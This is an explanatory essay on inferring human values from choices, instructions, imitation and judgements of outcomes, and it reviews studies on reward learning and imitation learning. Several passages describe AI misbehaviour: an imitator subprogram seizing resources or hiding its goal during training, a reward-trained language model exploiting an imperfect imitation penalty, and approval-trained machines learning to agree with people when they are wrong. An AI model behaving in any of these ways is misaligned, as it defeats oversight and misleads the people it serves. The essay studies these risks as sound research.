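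Some biases leave no trace in a person's choices. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a simple model of someone learning by trial and error. Imagine a diner who tries several restaurants. At one of them a meal is good with probability μ. If good meals seem good to the diner with probability u, and bad ones seem good with probability v, the share that seem good is

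ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

With μ = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.4, this comes to 0.7. If the same bias applies everywhere, the diner will behave exactly like an unbiased diner whose restaurants really are that much better. An observer who sees only where the diner eats can't tell which of the two they are watching.

An observer who can intervene may be able to detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. If the observer arranges a long enough run of bad meals at a diner's favourite restaurant, an unbiased diner will probably stop going, while one who explains every bad meal away will keep coming back. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a test can work, but it can fail for biases that do not depend on the person's existing beliefs. It also requires a machine to disappoint people on purpose, which would be hard to justify in medicine or personal finance.

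### What even perfect conduct leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions an observer could not tell apart even with unlimited data and a correct model of how the person chooses. Some of the differences between these functions are harmless. For example, one function might add a bonus for entering a room and subtract it when the person leaves, which need not change any decision.

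Some uncertainties about what people value matter when circumstances change. Suppose a door leads to a garden half the time and to a cellar otherwise. Someone's choices about the door show only the average value of going through it. If that average is zero, the garden might be worth 10 and the cellar −10, or both might be worth nothing. A machine that infers the wrong values will do no harm in that building, but in another, where the door always leads to the cellar, it might send people somewhere they hate. Watching people in several different environments can reduce this uncertainty.

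Perfect conduct also reveals little about how bad the avoided options are. If a sensible cyclist always rides along the river, an observer can infer that the motorway is no better, but not whether it is slightly slower or deadly. A less reliable cyclist would sometimes take the motorway, and how rarely this happened would indicate how bad it was. Nobody would want to collect this kind of evidence about murder, because some people would have to commit it.

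### Prohibitions, reasons and ideals

Everyday conduct provides very little evidence about untested prohibitions. If a nurse has never had a chance to steal morphine, her record is the same whether or not she would steal it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for a value scale on which no amount of a lesser good can make up for a loss of a greater one. No finite record of choices could establish that someone has such a scale, because a person who has turned down every bribe so far might accept a larger one. A person can state the prohibition in a sentence, though the sentence might not be true of them.

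The reasons for an action are also hard to see. A shopkeeper who gives the right change may be honest or may be afraid of losing customers. The difference hardly matters until a machine that learned from the shopkeeper can cheat unnoticed.

People also fail to live up to their ideals. A woman may think she should visit her father more often, but her conduct shows that she prefers to stay at home. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes this as a general pattern in which stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or what sounds good to others, while choices reflect constraints and trade-offs. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) suggests that AI agents trained on human data may inherit this gap between stated preferences and choices.

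Ellis and Huang tested how well people's past choices and their written instructions each predict what they will choose next. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants could look back at their choices as they wrote. Later they chose from 13 new pairs. A Claude model given only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, while one given only the instructions predicted 71%. A model needed only two earlier choices to predict as well as it did from the instructions.

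This difference is less than half a question out of 13. It disappeared when an AI wrote the instructions, so the preferences could be put into words, but people had trouble doing it. About half the participants conveyed their preferences better through choices and a quarter through instructions. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did not choose the more accurate one significantly more often than chance.

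The experiment treats people's later choices as the truth, which is questionable when people are inconsistent. For example, someone may prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, yet prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so the preference should not change under the standard theory of rational choice. Participants who often switched this way were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. But a person who wrote a consistent rule and then broke it might well think the choice was the mistake.

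### Copying people instead

A separate proposal is to train a machine to do what a person would do, without working out what the person values. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even a very advanced imitator of humans would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained control over all of humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A machine that did both would be imitating humans extremely poorly, and training pushes it to imitate them well.

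Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that something could go wrong inside the imitator. One is that predicting people well might require a subprogram that decides what to think about, and that this subprogram might seize control of the world's resources to improve its predictions. They answer that the subprogram's actions have never affected anything outside the computation, so it has no reason to model them as affecting the world.

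Another argument is that a subprogram with its own goal might imitate people faithfully during training and pursue that goal later. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a subprogram would do nothing during training except approve the work of other parts of the network, so further training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They put less weight on this reply because it depends on how engineers build the network.

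The main argument also has a weakness, because the only reason no human has taken control of humanity may be that nobody has been able to. Recordings of people with ordinary power are weak evidence of what they would do with much more, just as recordings of normal flights did not prepare cloned autopilots for unusual situations. The point about extinction is more convincing, since it is hard to think of many people who would want humanity to go extinct.

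A faithful copy of ordinary people could still do harm short of extinction, because it would lie, flatter and lose its temper as they do. Engineers could copy only admirable people, or only people's better moments, but they would then need to decide which conduct was good, and copying was supposed to avoid that problem.

Real copies are also imperfect. Companies usually train a language model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, show how this penalty can fail. Suppose a new situation arises in which a trusted person would never take a certain action. The imitator has not seen the situation before, so it cannot rule the action out and gives it a probability of 1%. A reward-seeking policy that always takes the action then pays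 a penalty of

log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6,

which a large enough reward can outweigh. Compared with the person instead of the copy, the penalty would be infinite.

More demonstrations help very slowly, because new situations keep arising. The proof concerns an idealised imitator, but Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model for reward and found that it exploited the same weakness. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

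In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. They prove a limit on how likely it is to cause an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The imitator also needs to ask less and less often. However, no computer could run the ideal version, and they say they lack the tools to test the proposal in practice.

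The remaining objection is that a perfect copy of a doctor cannot cure a disease that no doctor can cure. Thousands of fast copies might achieve more than one person, but a machine that learns what people are trying to do can improve on how they do it, as the Stanford helicopter improved on its pilot's flights. Developers who want more than human ability therefore have a strong incentive to train the machine for reward as well, which brings back the danger that it will exploit an imperfect copy.

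### Principles, demonstrations and judgements

People can also teach a machine by judging outcomes. Someone who could never compose a good tune can often say which of two is better. Judgements can cover things that nobody would do, which demonstrations rarely show. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between pieces of behaviour would determine the reward for everything that could happen.

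This result depends on people's judgements being noisy in a particular way. If someone always prefers A to B, their choices show only the order, but if they choose A 60% of the time, their choices also show that the two are close in value. Real people's judgements may not be noisy in this way, and people can judge only what they see. A machine that learns from their approval may learn to agree with them even when they are wrong.

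What people approve of also differs from what they do. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) points out that human feedback datasets can contain both answers people wrote and answers other people preferred. A model trained to give the preferred answers may be more patient than most of the people who wrote them.

| What the machine has to learn | Written principles | Demonstrations | Judgements of outcomes |
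|---|---|---|---|
| What never to do | Well, if someone thinks of it | Poorly | Well, using imagined cases |
| Reasons | Well | Only by inference | Only by inference |
| Ideals people fail to meet | Well | Poorly | Fairly well |
| How to balance competing aims | Often vaguely | Well, where people face the choice | Well, with enough comparisons |
| Results beyond human skill | The aim only | Poorly | Well, if people can recognise them |

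Written principles are useful only if the machine understands and follows them, though training an AI on documents about its intended character has improved its conduct in some tests. Written principles also tend to leave difficult cases open. For example, "be honest and kind" does not settle what to say about a friend's bad cooking.

The three kinds of evidence may also conflict. Suppose a man writes that honesty always comes first, but praises a meal he disliked and later judges that he was right to. The principle may have been too simple, or he may be making excuses. A machine serving him should ask which it is.
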